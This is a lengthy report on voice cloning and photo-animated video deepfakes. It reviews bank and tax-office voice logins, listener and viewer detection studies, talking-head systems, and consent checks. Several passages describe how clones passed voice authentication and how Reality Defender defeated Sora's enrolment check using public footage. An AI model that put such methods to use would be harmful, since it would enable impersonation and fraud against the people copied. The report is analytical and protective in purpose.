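Journalists had broken into their own accounts with voice clones two years before the Zhejiang study. Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* describes how Joseph Cox of Vice got past Lloyds Bank's voice check in 2023 with a clone made from five minutes of his speech. Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* describes a similar test by a Guardian journalist on Centrelink, Australia's welfare service. At the time, 3.8 million people had used Centrelink's voice login, and over 7.1 million had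 used the Australian tax office's. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared bank voice ID "defeated", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections*.

Most banks and agencies have nevertheless kept voice logins. Lloyds Bank still compares a voice to a fingerprint on its *Voice ID* page. HSBC tells British customers on its *Telephone banking* page that fraudsters "can't replicate your voice", although Wang and colleagues write that HSBC has suspended its Voice ID, which may refer to another country. In the United States, Chase offers voice login to most customers, according to its page *Security as unique as your voice*, and Piedmont Advantage Credit Union announced a new service for the beginning of 2026 in *PACU to Implement Voice ID Authentication Soon!*

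Public agencies have done the same. HMRC, the British tax authority, scheduled voice login for five more groups of callers between July and November 2025, according to its *Voice Biometrics Project* (2025). The Australian and New Zealand tax offices still offer it, according to the ATO's *Privacy notice* (2026) and Inland Revenue's *Voice ID* page, last updated in September 2026.

An impostor can pass a voice login with speech that matches the victim's voiceprint, which is a stored speaker embedding. Some of the Zhejiang clones passed on all eight systems. HMRC's *Voice Identification Privacy Notice* tells callers that voiceprints "cannot be replicated or stolen". HMRC may well guard them closely, but an impostor can use cloned speech without having the voiceprint.

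The clearest withdrawal was by Amazon's cloud division, which on 20 May 2026 stopped supporting the voice login it sold to call centres, as announced in AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*. The withdrawal is weak evidence that voice clones drove Amazon out. In Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*, the fraud consultant Simon Marchand blames Amazon's lack of expertise and investment. Microsoft, by contrast, announced a voice login for call centres, due for general release on 15 September 2026. Companies can combine it with one-time passwords and security questions, according to Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) notice.

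Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, told banks in August 2025 to step up deepfake detection, especially because of attacks on their identity checks. Its *E-Banking Security ABCD* (2025) reports that banks with such measures improved their ability to detect sophisticated real-time attacks by more than 95%, but doesn't give the number of attacks or separate voices from faces. Chase is building defences against fake voices on incoming calls, according to American Banker's *Chase adds login step to fight Face ID spoofing, AI deepfakes*.

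### "Only one factor among several"

The industry usually replies that a voice alone isn't enough to get into an account. HSBC's *Frequently Asked Questions* for business customers in Hong Kong cites additional controls and the regulator's rule that banks use more than one factor. *DRN-6253088*, a 2026 decision by Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service about a customer whom Halifax had refused voice login, also describes voice recognition as one of several measures.

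How much a second check helps depends on how hard it is for a thief to pass. If a clone passes the voice check 45% of the time and the thief has a 1% chance of passing a second, unrelated check, the thief gets past both 0.45% of the time. If the second check only asks for an account number the thief already has, the thief still gets past both 45% of the time.

Some second factors are strong. HSBC's British customers can confirm a call in the bank's app, which a thief can't do with a voice alone. Those at Halifax and HMRC look weaker. According to Halifax's *Voice ID* page, a caller who enters account details and says a fixed phrase can transfer money and pay bills through the automated service. At HMRC, the voiceprint replaces the security questions. Both may also run unpublished checks, such as whether the call comes from a familiar number. Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, says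 it applies additional tests when it notices unusual circumstances, according to YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government voice recognition*.

### People whose voices are public

Wang and colleagues advise people to share fewer voice samples, but this comes too late for someone with hours of talks online. They also recommend that services never rely on voice alone. That advice is more useful, and a customer can partly act on it without waiting for the bank.

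Voice login is optional at Chase, HMRC and both tax offices, and Lloyds lets customers withdraw their consent. A public figure has good reason to opt out wherever a voice replaces a password or other secret, and to ask whether a voice match is enough to move money. They may also need to ask whether they have a voiceprint on file, because Chase creates one during an ordinary customer service call.

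Opting out of voice login often means going back to security questions. These offer poor protection to anyone whose birthplace, family and career are public, so a PIN or confirmation in an app is better where the bank offers one. At home, the simplest precaution is to turn off voice purchases and voice access to private information on a smart speaker.

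## A hundred public figures cloned from interview clips: what listeners accept

Tang and Groh's VIPBench tests how often people hear a clone as the person it copies. It uses clips from YouTube interviews and podcasts of 100 celebrities who speak American English. The celebrities are split evenly between men and women, and between people under 45 and people 55 or older. They speak five varieties of American English, including Southern and African American English.

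Each celebrity had one fixed reference clip. Listeners heard it, then a beep, then a second clip, and said whether the same person was speaking in both. The second clip was a genuine recording, a clone made with Cartesia's commercial system Sonic 3, or a blend of two cloned voices. The recordings averaged 11.6 seconds, so a typical clone was made from about that much speech. The 1,290 listeners gave 124,876 answers, about two thirds of them on blends.

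The table shows the main results alongside those of Barrington and colleagues, who had 304 people compare clips of ordinary Americans in a similar way.

| Pair of clips | "Same person" answers in VIPBench (average) | "Same person" answers in the test by Barrington and colleagues (median listener) |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts of one real recording | 91% | not tested |
| Two real recordings of one person | 69% | 100% |
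| A real recording and a clone of the same person | 59% | 83% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 26% | 11% |
| A real recording and a clone of someone else | 27% | 4% |

### Why 69% is the yardstick

Listeners in VIPBench accepted a second genuine recording as the same person about 69% of the time, so a flawless clone would score about 69%. People sound different from one interview to the next, and strangers often mistake the difference for a new speaker. The clones scored ten points lower than the genuine recordings.

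Tang and Groh used 400 genuine pairs of clips and made each of the 400 clones from the second clip in one of those pairs. The comparison is fair because listeners judged both the second clip and its clone against the first clip. The 91% for two parts of one recording would be too strict a standard, since both parts share a microphone, a room and a mood.

Listeners said "same person" in 26% of answers about two different people. That share was 43.3 points higher when they compared two genuine recordings of one person, and 33.5 points higher when they compared a genuine recording with a clone. The increase for clones was therefore about 77% of the increase for genuine recordings.

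The clones varied widely around the average, with some convincing nearly everyone who heard them and others almost no one. Of the clones, 26% were rejected by most of their listeners and another 16% split them evenly. For the second genuine recordings, the figures were 17% and 2%. These shares somewhat exaggerate the gap, because each clone got only about ten answers and each genuine pair about forty, and ties are more likely with fewer answers.

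Acceptance rose with the celebrity's share of the blended voice but had no sharp threshold, so an imperfect likeness still convinces some listeners. Listeners said "same person" 24% of the time when at most a tenth of the blend was the celebrity's voice, 37% when about half was, and 50% when more than nine tenths was.

Listeners also differ in how readily they accept a match, so a fake that one follower of a public figure dismisses may convince another. Tang and Groh randomly split each of 393 active listeners' answers into two halves, and a person's tendency to say "same" in one half correlated strongly with their tendency to say it in the other (0.72).

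Strangers accepted only 69% of genuine recordings, so even many comments that a public figure's clip "doesn't sound like her" are poor evidence of forgery.

VIPBench is a limited guide to cloning in general. All the clones in its main set came from one commercial system, and VIPBench includes no private individuals. Ten listeners gave 30% of the answers.

### Why another test found 80%

The gap between the 59% in VIPBench and the roughly 80% that Barrington and colleagues report probably comes mostly from the tests rather than the clones. The two studies' results for genuine pairs differ even more. On a scale where pairs from two different people score 0% and genuine pairs score 100%, the median listener's answers put the clones in the second study at (83.3 − 11.1)/(100 − 11.1), or about 81%. That is close to the 77% in VIPBench, although VIPBench's figure uses averages, which aren't strictly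 comparable with medians.

The biggest difference between the tests is probably the recordings. Barrington and colleagues' speakers answered 32 prompts through one web application, so the microphone and room probably changed little between clips. The clones were made from the first two answers in that series, so they had the same advantage. VIPBench compares different interviews, sometimes recorded with different equipment or with the speaker in a different mood. Its 91% for two parts of one recording is therefore more comparable to the other study's 100%.

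The kind of speech also differed. The clips in VIPBench are conversational, while three quarters of the pairs in the test by Barrington and colleagues were single sentences read from a script. They found that scripted speech was associated with more "same person" answers. They also used a different cloning system, ElevenLabs, and neither study can separate the effect of the system from that of the recordings.

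VIPBench better reflects the situation where someone posts a new fake statement and followers compare it with an interview they once heard. The other test is closer to a forgery that inserts a few sentences into a real lecture, with genuine speech from the same microphone before and after them.

Barrington and colleagues also found that listeners gave more "same person" answers for men's voices than for women's. Their analysis combined genuine pairs with clones, so it doesn't show that women's voices are harder to clone. Listeners may be stricter when they match women's voices.

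### Telling a clone from a real voice

Listeners do little better when asked whether a voice is real. In the other test by Barrington and colleagues, 300 people correctly identified about 60% of clones and 67% of real recordings, where guessing would give 50%. One in five did no better than chance on the clones. All the participants had heard examples of synthetic voices beforehand and were giving the task their full attention, so someone who isn't expecting a fake would probably notice less.

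In experiments by Lavan and colleagues, listeners tended to mistake clones for human voices, and for some speakers the clone seemed more real than the person's own recording. The clones were made with cheap tools and small amounts of speech.

Listeners judged longer, less scripted speech more accurately. When Barrington and colleagues played 25 further clips to 30 people, the median accuracy was 57% for scripted speech, 77% for unscripted speech and 83% for clips that combined the two. There were too few clips to separate the effect of length from that of scripting. The researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. An audience can't question a recording, and officials often make announcements in short prepared statements, the kind of speech that listeners judged least accurately.

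Hearing a sample of the real voice first doesn't seem to help listeners much. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, cloned four well-known newsreaders, including Lester Holt of NBC and Sophie Raworth of the BBC, from at least an hour of speech each. Thirty listeners heard about 15 seconds of each newsreader's real voice, then correctly identified 63% of the clones and 70% of the real clips. Listeners who had heard no sample did about as well, but the studies used different cloning systems, so this doesn't show that the sample was useless.

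Watching for a sequence of digits on a screen while listening didn't significantly change listeners' accuracy (66% correct against 68%). Gohsen and colleagues had expected distraction to lower it, since people often half-listen to social media. Accuracy rose to 75% when the voice played over news footage that didn't show the newsreader. They can't say why, and the footage always came last, when listeners had already had some practice. Many of the results in the 12 earlier listening studies they reviewed fall between 60 and 80%.

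Listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) gave the right answer 37.5% of the time, far below that range. The 22 listeners, all in the United States, heard 16 openings of scam calls, each 10 to 15 seconds long. Two synthetic voices and two men recruited online delivered the same four scripts, once calmly and once urgently. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "synthetic" for five of the eight human clips.

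Listeners could answer "unsure", and Bhatti and colleagues counted that as wrong, so the 37.5% doesn't mean that people are worse than a coin toss. Someone who answered "unsure" a quarter of the time and guessed the rest of the time would be right in 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% of cases. The sensitivity is more informative, because it compares how often listeners call synthetic clips synthetic with how often they call human clips synthetic. It was close to zero, so the listeners could hardly tell the two apart.

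Even that result is narrow, because the synthetic voices were stock voices from the company Play.ht, not clones of specific people. The scripts included "uh" and "um", which listeners often took as signs of a human speaker. There were only two human speakers, so a wooden reading by one of them could account for several errors. The study is better evidence that hesitations and emotion are unreliable clues than of how often people detect synthetic voices in general.

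Training people to recognize synthetic voices has had mixed results. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic voices but didn't make them better at telling those voices from real ones. Gohsen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which training did help. In the scam-call test, people who had taken security awareness courses got about 6.4 of the 16 clips right, compared with an average of 6.0 for all participants.

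### Does knowing the speaker help?

Research on genuine voices gives reason to expect that it does. In Tang and Groh's summary, listeners match two unfamiliar voices by comparing how they sound at that moment, but draw on long-term memory to recognise a familiar one. People who know a speaker are less likely to mistake two real recordings of that person for recordings of two different people.

This experience could make listeners either more or less likely to accept a clone. A colleague may put a clone's oddities down to a cold or a bad line, or may remember the director's rhythm well enough to notice that the clone's is wrong. The studies of friends and relatives described earlier offer some support for both possibilities.

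VIPBench has data on whether listeners accept fewer clones of voices they know. After each pair, listeners picked the first speaker's name from four options or said they didn't know. They picked the right name in about 22% of trials, which Tang and Groh call familiar. Some of these were lucky guesses, and knowing a celebrity from television is very different from working with someone. Tang and Groh use the familiar trials mainly to check their ranking of speaker-recognition programs. They also published the individual answers, labeled by familiarity, so other researchers can compare how often listeners accepted clones in familiar and unfamiliar trials.

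In *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 17 Mandarin speakers whether pairs of short sentences came from the same woman. The listeners knew two of the four women, and the other two were strangers. Some of the sentences were synthetic, made by a program that changes one person's recording to sound like another's.

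Listeners judged 92% of the pairs with only real speech correctly, and 85% of those that paired a real voice with its synthetic copy. Knowing the speaker didn't significantly change accuracy, but it made answers about a tenth of a second faster and lowered similarity ratings from 3.9 to 3.6 out of 7. The lower ratings were across all the pairs, including those with no synthetic speech, so they don't show that acquaintances are better at noticing a copy, though Zhou and colleagues read them as a sign of finer discrimination. With 17 listeners, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on accuracy.

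### The professor's voice

The best-known test with people who knew the speaker is reported in *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (Barnekow, Binder and colleagues, 2021). The team, at Offenburg University in Germany, cloned a professor's voice from a little over three hours of his speech, half of it from Zoom lectures. Listeners judged 11 fake clips, including a request to enter an A+ as a grade, and 10 real ones. They detected only 37% of the fakes.

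That figure is the average for all 102 listeners, only 33 of whom were the professor's students, but others, including Gohsen and colleagues, now cite it as a result for people who knew him.

| Listeners | Number | Score on fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Students who knew him only from online lectures | 19 | 55% |
| Students who knew him in person | 14 | 63% |
| Faculty members and colleagues | 17 | 27% |
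| Others, about two thirds of whom didn't know his voice | 52 | 27% |
| Everyone | 102 | 37% |

The scores also give some answers more weight than others, so they aren't simple shares of fakes detected. Listeners could answer "fake", "rather fake", "rather real", "real" or "no idea". Barnekow and colleagues excluded "no idea" and gave the two "rather" answers half weight. If a correct "rather fake" earned half a point, someone who chose among the other four answers at random would score (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 37.5%. On that reading, listeners as a whole performed at chance, and the students did clearly better.

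The students' scores look like evidence that familiarity helps, especially because those who had met the professor did best. But his colleagues scored no better than a group made up mostly of strangers. Barnekow and colleagues point out that the students were younger, worked with computers and may have been more motivated, and that some may have replayed the clips against instructions. Any of these could explain the students' advantage.

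The researchers had added noise, echo and other flaws to the real clips so that listeners couldn't identify them by their clean sound. Some listeners said they had judged by sound quality, which would have led them to reject the professor's real voice.

The technology has also changed. In the same study, one hour of speech by Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, was too little for a usable clone, and about half the sentences from a model trained on two hours were obviously artificial. Each clone in VIPBench needed only one short clip. Students who noticed the flaws of a 2021 clone might not notice those of a current one.

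It is therefore still unclear whether close colleagues can reliably reject a good modern clone. A convincing test would play the same clones and genuine recordings to people who know the speaker and to similar people who don't, without warning either group about fakes. None of these studies did that. Until one does, an organisation has little basis for letting staff approve a payment or confirm a statement because the voice sounded right, whereas calling the person back on a known number doesn't rely on recognising the voice.

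### Accents that come out too standard

Accent is one feature that people who know a speaker might notice. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. They gave three commercial services about 20 seconds of speech from each person, then asked 67 native Mandarin speakers to compare the clones with the originals.

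Listeners rated the clones of accented speakers as less like the originals. The difference was statistically reliable for two of the services, MiniMax and AnyVoice, but not for ElevenLabs, whose clones got lower ratings overall. Listeners also found the clones easier to understand than the real recordings, especially for accented speakers. A plausible explanation is that the services shift an accent towards the standard, which makes the speech clearer but less like the person.

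Speaker embeddings largely missed this. Three of five programs measured a greater distance between clone and original for accented speakers, but the difference disappeared once Yang and colleagues accounted for how much each speaker's real clips varied from one another. A good similarity score therefore doesn't guarantee that a clone has kept the speaker's accent.

The study has two limitations. The accented and standard speakers came from different collections of recordings, so some of the difference may be due to recording conditions. The researchers also excluded listeners from the accented speakers' dialect region, who might have been the first to notice a wrong vowel.

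Tests in English gave more even results, at least when listeners didn't know the speakers. In *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) recruited 250 people with African, American, Australian, British or Indian accents. Each compared real recordings in their own accent with clones, without knowing which was which, and rated how well one voice matched the other's way of speaking. Clones from Speechify received average ratings of 69% and those from ElevenLabs 78.5%, with little variation between accents.

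People who heard clones of themselves were more critical. Michel and colleagues cloned the voices of 26 other people from a minute of speech each and told them which recordings were clones. Eight said Speechify had neutralised their accent, and five said it had given them the wrong one. ElevenLabs did better. Eight people found its clone indistinguishable from their own recording, in some cases including the stumbles, but six said it exaggerated their accent or made it sound filtered.

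Part of this contrast may come from the labels, since people who know they are hearing a clone listen for faults. But the two groups were also judging different things. A stranger from Lagos can tell whether a scientist's clone sounds broadly Nigerian, but not whether it has her particular accent, as her relatives and close colleagues can. If the clone makes her sound more British or American than she is, they may find it odd, while an audience abroad that has never heard her speak has no reason to.

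## One photograph made to speak, and the consent checks of video services

A forged video of a scientist needs a face as well as a voice, and one photograph can now supply the face. But a photograph shows a person from one angle with one expression, so the program has to get other details from somewhere else, including how the mouth moves, what the teeth look like and how the head turns.

### How a program animates a picture

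Talking-head generation works in three steps. A program first turns the picture into a description of the person's features, such as the shape of the face, the skin and the hair. It then works out how the head and face should move, using either a soundtrack or a video of somebody else. For a soundtrack, it uses a model that has learned from many videos which mouth shapes, blinks and nods tend to go with which sounds. For a video, it transfers the other person's movements. Finally, the program draws each frame by combining the description with the movement for that moment. The soundtrack can be made with a voice clone, so a portrait and a few seconds of speech are enough to start from.

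A photograph is difficult to animate because it mixes identity with movement. If the person is laughing in the picture, the program must not treat the wide mouth as a permanent feature. In *VASA-1*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe how they trained a Microsoft system to separate identity from movement. They took two frames of one person from the same video and made a new image with the head position of one and the expression of the other. They made this image twice, starting once from each frame, and trained the program until the two results matched. They also transferred one person's movements to another person's face, and penalised the program when face-recognition software matched the result less closely to the person whose face it was. This penalty raised the average match from 0.72 to 0.80, on a scale that works like speaker similarity.

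### From 32 pictures to one

Before 2019, making a realistic copy of one person's talking head required several minutes of video or a large set of photographs, plus hours of training for that person alone. In *Few-Shot Adversarial Learning of Realistic Neural Talking Head Models*, Zakharov, Shysheya and colleagues (2019) reduced the material needed to a handful of pictures. Their system first learned from videos of many people. For a new person, it computed a list of numbers from each picture and averaged the lists, much as the early Google system did with snippets of speech. It could then be fine-tuned on the same pictures.

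The researchers showed people three pictures of one person, each from a different video. Two were real and one was generated, and people had to find the fake. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Pictures of the person | Fake found, with fine-tuning | Fake found, without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 43% |
| 8 | 39% | 40% |
| 32 | 33% | 38% |

If people either spot the fake or guess at random, the share *s* who spot it with one picture and fine-tuning satisfies s + (1 − s)/3 = 0.46, so *s* is about 19%. It falls to about 9% with eight pictures and to zero with 32. Fine-tuning helped only with the larger number of pictures, although the two versions also differed in their general training.

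More pictures of a person helped only when the system had been trained on enough other people. When it was trained on a collection about a tenth the size, viewers spotted the fake 62% of the time with one picture and 61% with 32. The two collections also differed in image quality and in the people tested, so the comparison is rough.

The test was easier for the system than a real forgery would be. People judged small still images, not video. The pictures, the movement and the frame the system had to imitate all came from one video of the same person, so the clothes and lighting matched. When Zakharov and colleagues used somebody else's movements instead, the face no longer looked quite like the right person. The system also could not control where the eyes looked.

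VASA-1 needs only one picture and an audio recording to make a video of a person talking. Xu and colleagues trained its movement model on videos of thousands of people. It runs live on a desktop computer at up to 40 frames a second, with a delay of about a sixth of a second. On short clips from interviews and news reports, VASA-1's videos scored 8.8 and real video scored 7.6 on an automated test of how well lips match sound, where higher scores mean a closer match.

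Scoring higher than real video doesn't mean that the lips look more natural than real ones. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher score to a setting that strengthens the soundtrack's influence. *Kandinsky S2V 1.0* (2026), which describes a newer system of the same kind, warns that models can raise such scores by exaggerating lip movements.

VASA-1 did less well on the rest of the head. From one frame to the next, its heads moved 60% as much as real ones in the interviews and news reports, and 78% as much in a set of lectures and coaching videos. It did not show people below the torso or model the separate movement of hair and clothing.

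ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, extended the method to the whole body. *OmniHuman-1* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that animates a close-up, half-length or full-length picture and can show the person gesturing, singing or handling objects. Combining several kinds of movement signal in training let the system learn from more footage. A forger could use a photograph of someone standing at a lectern as well as a passport-style portrait.

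### The one-picture systems of 2026

*LongCat-Video-Avatar 1.6 Technical Report* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares six systems that make a video from a picture and a speech recording, using 508 such pairs. The researchers work for the Chinese company Meituan, which made two of the six systems. People who had passed a qualifying test watched two videos made from the same pair and chose the better one, casting 33,051 votes in total.

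ByteDance's OmniHuman-2.0 came first, and viewers preferred it to second-placed LongCat 1.6 in 75% of direct comparisons. LongCat 1.6 is an open model that people can run on their own computers. It won 72 to 77% of votes against each of three commercial systems: Kling Avatar 2.0, ByteDance's 2025 system OmniHuman-1.5, and one from the American company HeyGen.

People who vote for the better video aren't necessarily choosing the closest likeness. Cai and colleagues found that OmniHuman-2.0 seemed to give faces and hair sharper detail than the photograph contained, while their own model stayed closer to the original. They suggest that this sharpening won votes. Their model came second, so they have an interest in that explanation, but they do show examples. Someone who works with the person in the photograph might also judge the sharpened face differently from a stranger.

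In a separate test, 270 people rated how human LongCat's videos looked. Those made from realistic pictures averaged 3.4 out of 5, up from 3.1 for the version released earlier in 2026. Experts who played the videos at half speed found mismatches between lips and sound in 82.5% of them. Cai and colleagues give no matching figure for real video, so slowing down a suspicious clip may be less useful than it appears from this result.

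Small errors also build up in long videos, because LongCat makes a video in short pieces and starts each piece from the last frames of the one before. In the previous version, for example, lips often became redder as the video went on. Cai and colleagues reduced this by training the model on its own imperfect output, and they report videos of more than ten minutes that keep their quality. The problem hardly affects a faked statement of half a minute.

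### What one photograph can't contain

A frontal portrait doesn't show the profile or the back of the head, and if the mouth is closed, it doesn't show the teeth. It also can't show habits, such as a lopsided smile at the end of a joke or a hand that chops the air with each point. Like voice-cloning models, models that animate a portrait fill these gaps with what is typical. VASA-1 does so by design. Its codes for movement are meant to exclude the person's identity, so it would use the same range of movements for any two people given the same soundtrack.

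Strangers have no reason to suspect that plausible-looking teeth are invented. Relatives and colleagues might notice at once that the teeth are wrong, but none of the tests described here used viewers who knew the person.

HeyGen's *Avatar V* (2026) describes a commercial system that uses video instead of a photograph. It accepts clips from a few seconds to several minutes long and uses the whole clip to generate new frames. According to HeyGen, short clips mainly provide the person's appearance, while longer ones also show the rhythm of speech, small habitual expressions and gestures.

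HeyGen tested Avatar V on 70 cases from public online videos, each with two clips of one person in different scenes. Each system received one clip as the reference, and the first frame and soundtrack of the other as a guide to what to produce. The table compares Avatar V with Kling O3 Pro, Google's Veo 3.1 and two ByteDance systems. Face similarity measures how closely faces match, as speaker similarity does for voices. The other scores come from HeyGen's trained raters, who didn't know which system had made each video.

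| Video | Face similarity | Rating for identity, 1 to 5 | Rating for natural movement, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recording | 0.861 | not reported | not reported |
| Avatar V | 0.840 | 4.98 | 4.48 |
| Kling O3 Pro | 0.838 | 4.18 | 4.21 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.823 | 4.84 | 4.13 |
| OmniHuman 1.5 | 0.732 | 4.70 | 3.59 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.714 | 4.34 | 3.88 |

The face-similarity program and the raters disagreed about which systems copied people well. Kling came within 0.002 of Avatar V on face similarity, but the raters gave it the lowest score for identity. OmniHuman 1.5, which starts from one picture, scored poorly on face similarity but did well with the raters. So face-similarity scores are no better than speaker-similarity scores at predicting what people will accept.

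Avatar V led OmniHuman 1.5 by 0.89 points on natural movement, where extra footage ought to help most, and by only 0.28 on identity. Its lead was larger, at 0.97 points, on visual quality, which has little to do with a person's habits. The systems also differ in many other ways. HeyGen makes Avatar V, and its test did not compare a short clip with a long one in the same model. The experiment by Zakharov and colleagues is still the clearest evidence that more pictures of a person improve the copy, but it used still frames and technology from 2019. It is unknown how much a modern system gains from ten minutes of video rather than ten seconds.

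The details a photograph leaves out offer little protection to people who often speak on camera. A 45-minute lecture filmed at 25 frames a second contains 67,500 pictures, usually including the speaker's profile, teeth and favourite gestures. A private person with one portrait online reveals less, but is no longer safe either. Farid (2025), in *This Month in Generative AI*, notes that inserting someone into sexual imagery used to take thousands of pictures and now takes one. The obvious targets were once actresses with large archives, but anyone with a photo online can now be targeted. Most of the victims are women who never agreed to it.

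### Whether viewers can tell

People are poor at spotting fake faces in still pictures. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, a 2026 review, found nine studies that measured how well people recognise realistic fake faces, and reports that untrained viewers mostly performed near chance on good fakes. Video gives viewers more clues, because the lips, eyes and head all have to move convincingly.

HeyGen tested this with pairs of videos, one made by Avatar V and one a real recording of the same person. Three trained raters each judged the same 18 pairs and picked the real video in 78% of the 54 judgments. HeyGen stresses that 11 of the 18 fakes fooled at least one rater. But the raters made only 12 mistakes in all, so just one fake fooled two of them, and a majority vote would have been right for the other 17 pairs. Most people who see a fake online have no real version to compare it with, so they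 would probably do worse.

Viewers did much worse in *DF26* (2026), a study of deepfake videos. They did worst on clips that the video generator LTX 2.3 made starting from the first frame of a real video, correctly calling them fake 25.2% of the time.

That is below chance, but people also called real videos fake 24.0% of the time, so they suspected the generated clips barely more often than the genuine ones. The comparison is fair because the real videos included those that had supplied the first frames. Still, this generator was the hardest to detect of those tested, and a clip that looks real can differ from the person it shows in ways only an acquaintance would notice. Programs picked up traces in these clips that people couldn't see.

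A third result is often relevant to news footage but provides little evidence about faces. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people sorted 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips of historical scenes, films and nature, and got 60% right. They often mistook real footage of natural scenery for AI-generated video. As with voices, viewers who know about fakes start to reject genuine material too.

A public figure can't count on strangers to recognise a good fake. A clip that "looks AI-generated" also doesn't give an organisation grounds to deny that the clip is real.

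### A replaced face in a live call

In live face replacement, a person sits in front of a camera and a program draws somebody else's face over theirs as they move. The impostor can answer questions, and the gestures and timing come from a real person, which removes some of the flaws that give away a face animated from a soundtrack.

The closest experiment, reported in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), tested something easier to notice. People talked by video with AI characters built with HeyGen and Tavus. Afterwards, 80.5% reported that they had realised within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI, 13% said it had taken them up to half a minute, and only 1% said they had never noticed. The question revealed that the characters were AI, so some people may have remembered noticing sooner than they did.

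They most often mentioned unnatural movement, tone of voice and facial expressions, and some mentioned delays before replies. In a call with a replaced face, a human impostor supplies the movement and the replies, so several of these clues would be weaker or missing. But the participants had never met the characters, and a colleague would know how the real person looks and talks. The 80.5% therefore does not estimate how many employees would notice a fake director.

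Real cases show that the deception can work, but not how often. Farid describes a finance worker in Hong Kong who paid out $25 million after a video conference with fraudsters posing as the company's chief financial officer. His short account doesn't say whether they replaced faces live or played prepared video, which can't be adapted to an unexpected question. Farid helped found a company that sells detection for video calls, but his account isn't the only evidence of the fraud.

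Identity checks often ask people to show their face live, but imitations can fool automated checks too. The American company Reality Defender used imitations of well-known people to defeat such a check in OpenAI's video app Sora. Organisations should therefore not trust a familiar face on a call more than a familiar voice.

### When the model may already know the person

All these systems work from material that someone supplies, but a case in China in February 2026 suggested that a model might not need all of it.

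ByteDance opened its video model Seedance 2.0 for testing on 7 February. Two days later Pan Tianhong, a popular video maker known as Tim who founded the technology outlet MediaStorm, published a demonstration whose results he called "terrifying". TechNode (2026) reported that he had uploaded a photograph of his face but no recording of his voice, and the model produced speech nearly identical to his real voice. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reported that the model also recreated his office and showed him from behind.

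The same day, the operators of Jimeng, the ByteDance app that offered the model, stopped accepting realistic photos or videos of people as reference material. The company also began to require users to record their own face and voice before they could create a digital double. TechNode described the first change as suspending a feature that turned photos of faces into voices. But the statement it quotes doesn't mention voices, and neither report shows that ByteDance ever built such a feature.

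The most likely explanation is that Seedance had learned from videos of Pan. A model trained on video with sound can connect a particular face with the voice that usually accompanies it, and can then produce that voice from a photograph. The office is the best evidence for this. A face gives some clues about a person's voice, because sex, age and build all affect pitch, but not about the furniture in their office. If the photograph didn't show the office, the model probably learned what it looked like from another source.

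The model may simply have picked a typical voice for a man of Pan's age and appearance, which happened to sound like him. Strangers often mistake one speaker for another, as Tang and Groh's listeners did. But Pan knows his own voice well, and people tend to be critical of clones of themselves. A written instruction that named him could also have helped, but neither report describes what he typed.

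The evidence that the voice came from training data remains circumstantial. ByteDance gave no cause in the statements that TechNode and Sixth Tone quote, and neither outlet reports a measured similarity between the two voices. A striking match also attracts millions of viewers, while photographs that produce the wrong voice go unpublished. Researchers could settle the question by giving the model photographs of people with many videos online and of similar people with none, then comparing the voices it produces.

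Other incidents make the explanation more plausible. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent* reports that Sora produced videos with the actor's face and voice without his agreement. OpenAI called these "unintentional generations" and strengthened its filters. Cranston has spent decades on screen, so a model trained on large amounts of video could easily have learned his likeness. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok’s new tool is at the gates* that Hollywood organisations accused Seedance 2.0 of using actors' likenesses without permission. The accusation doesn't prove what was in the training data, and Pan isn't a Hollywood actor.

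If a model can reproduce a person from its training data, a forger needs only one photograph, or perhaps only a name. Taking old videos down wouldn't change a model already trained on them. This applies almost only to people with large public archives, and a model is much less likely to have learned the likeness of an obscure official with two recorded speeches.

### Sora and its recorded enrolment

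In a consent check, a service tries to confirm that the person being copied has agreed. OpenAI included one in the Sora app, which it launched on 30 September 2025. Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded their face and voice, and the app checked that a live person was in front of the camera. OpenAI first called the resulting likeness a cameo and later a character. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), users decided who could use their likeness, could see every video made with it, including drafts, and could withdraw permission at any time. The app was meant to block videos of public figures who hadn't enrolled.

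The copies were good but not flawless. Farid, a professor who studies forged media, enrolled himself, had his double explain a mathematical concept from a balloon above the pyramids, and called the likeness "not perfect".

Some users got round the limits within hours of the public launch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes*, reported that Reality Defender defeated the enrolment check within 24 hours. The company's researchers used public footage from earnings calls and interviews to imitate company heads and entertainers, and succeeded with every person they tried.

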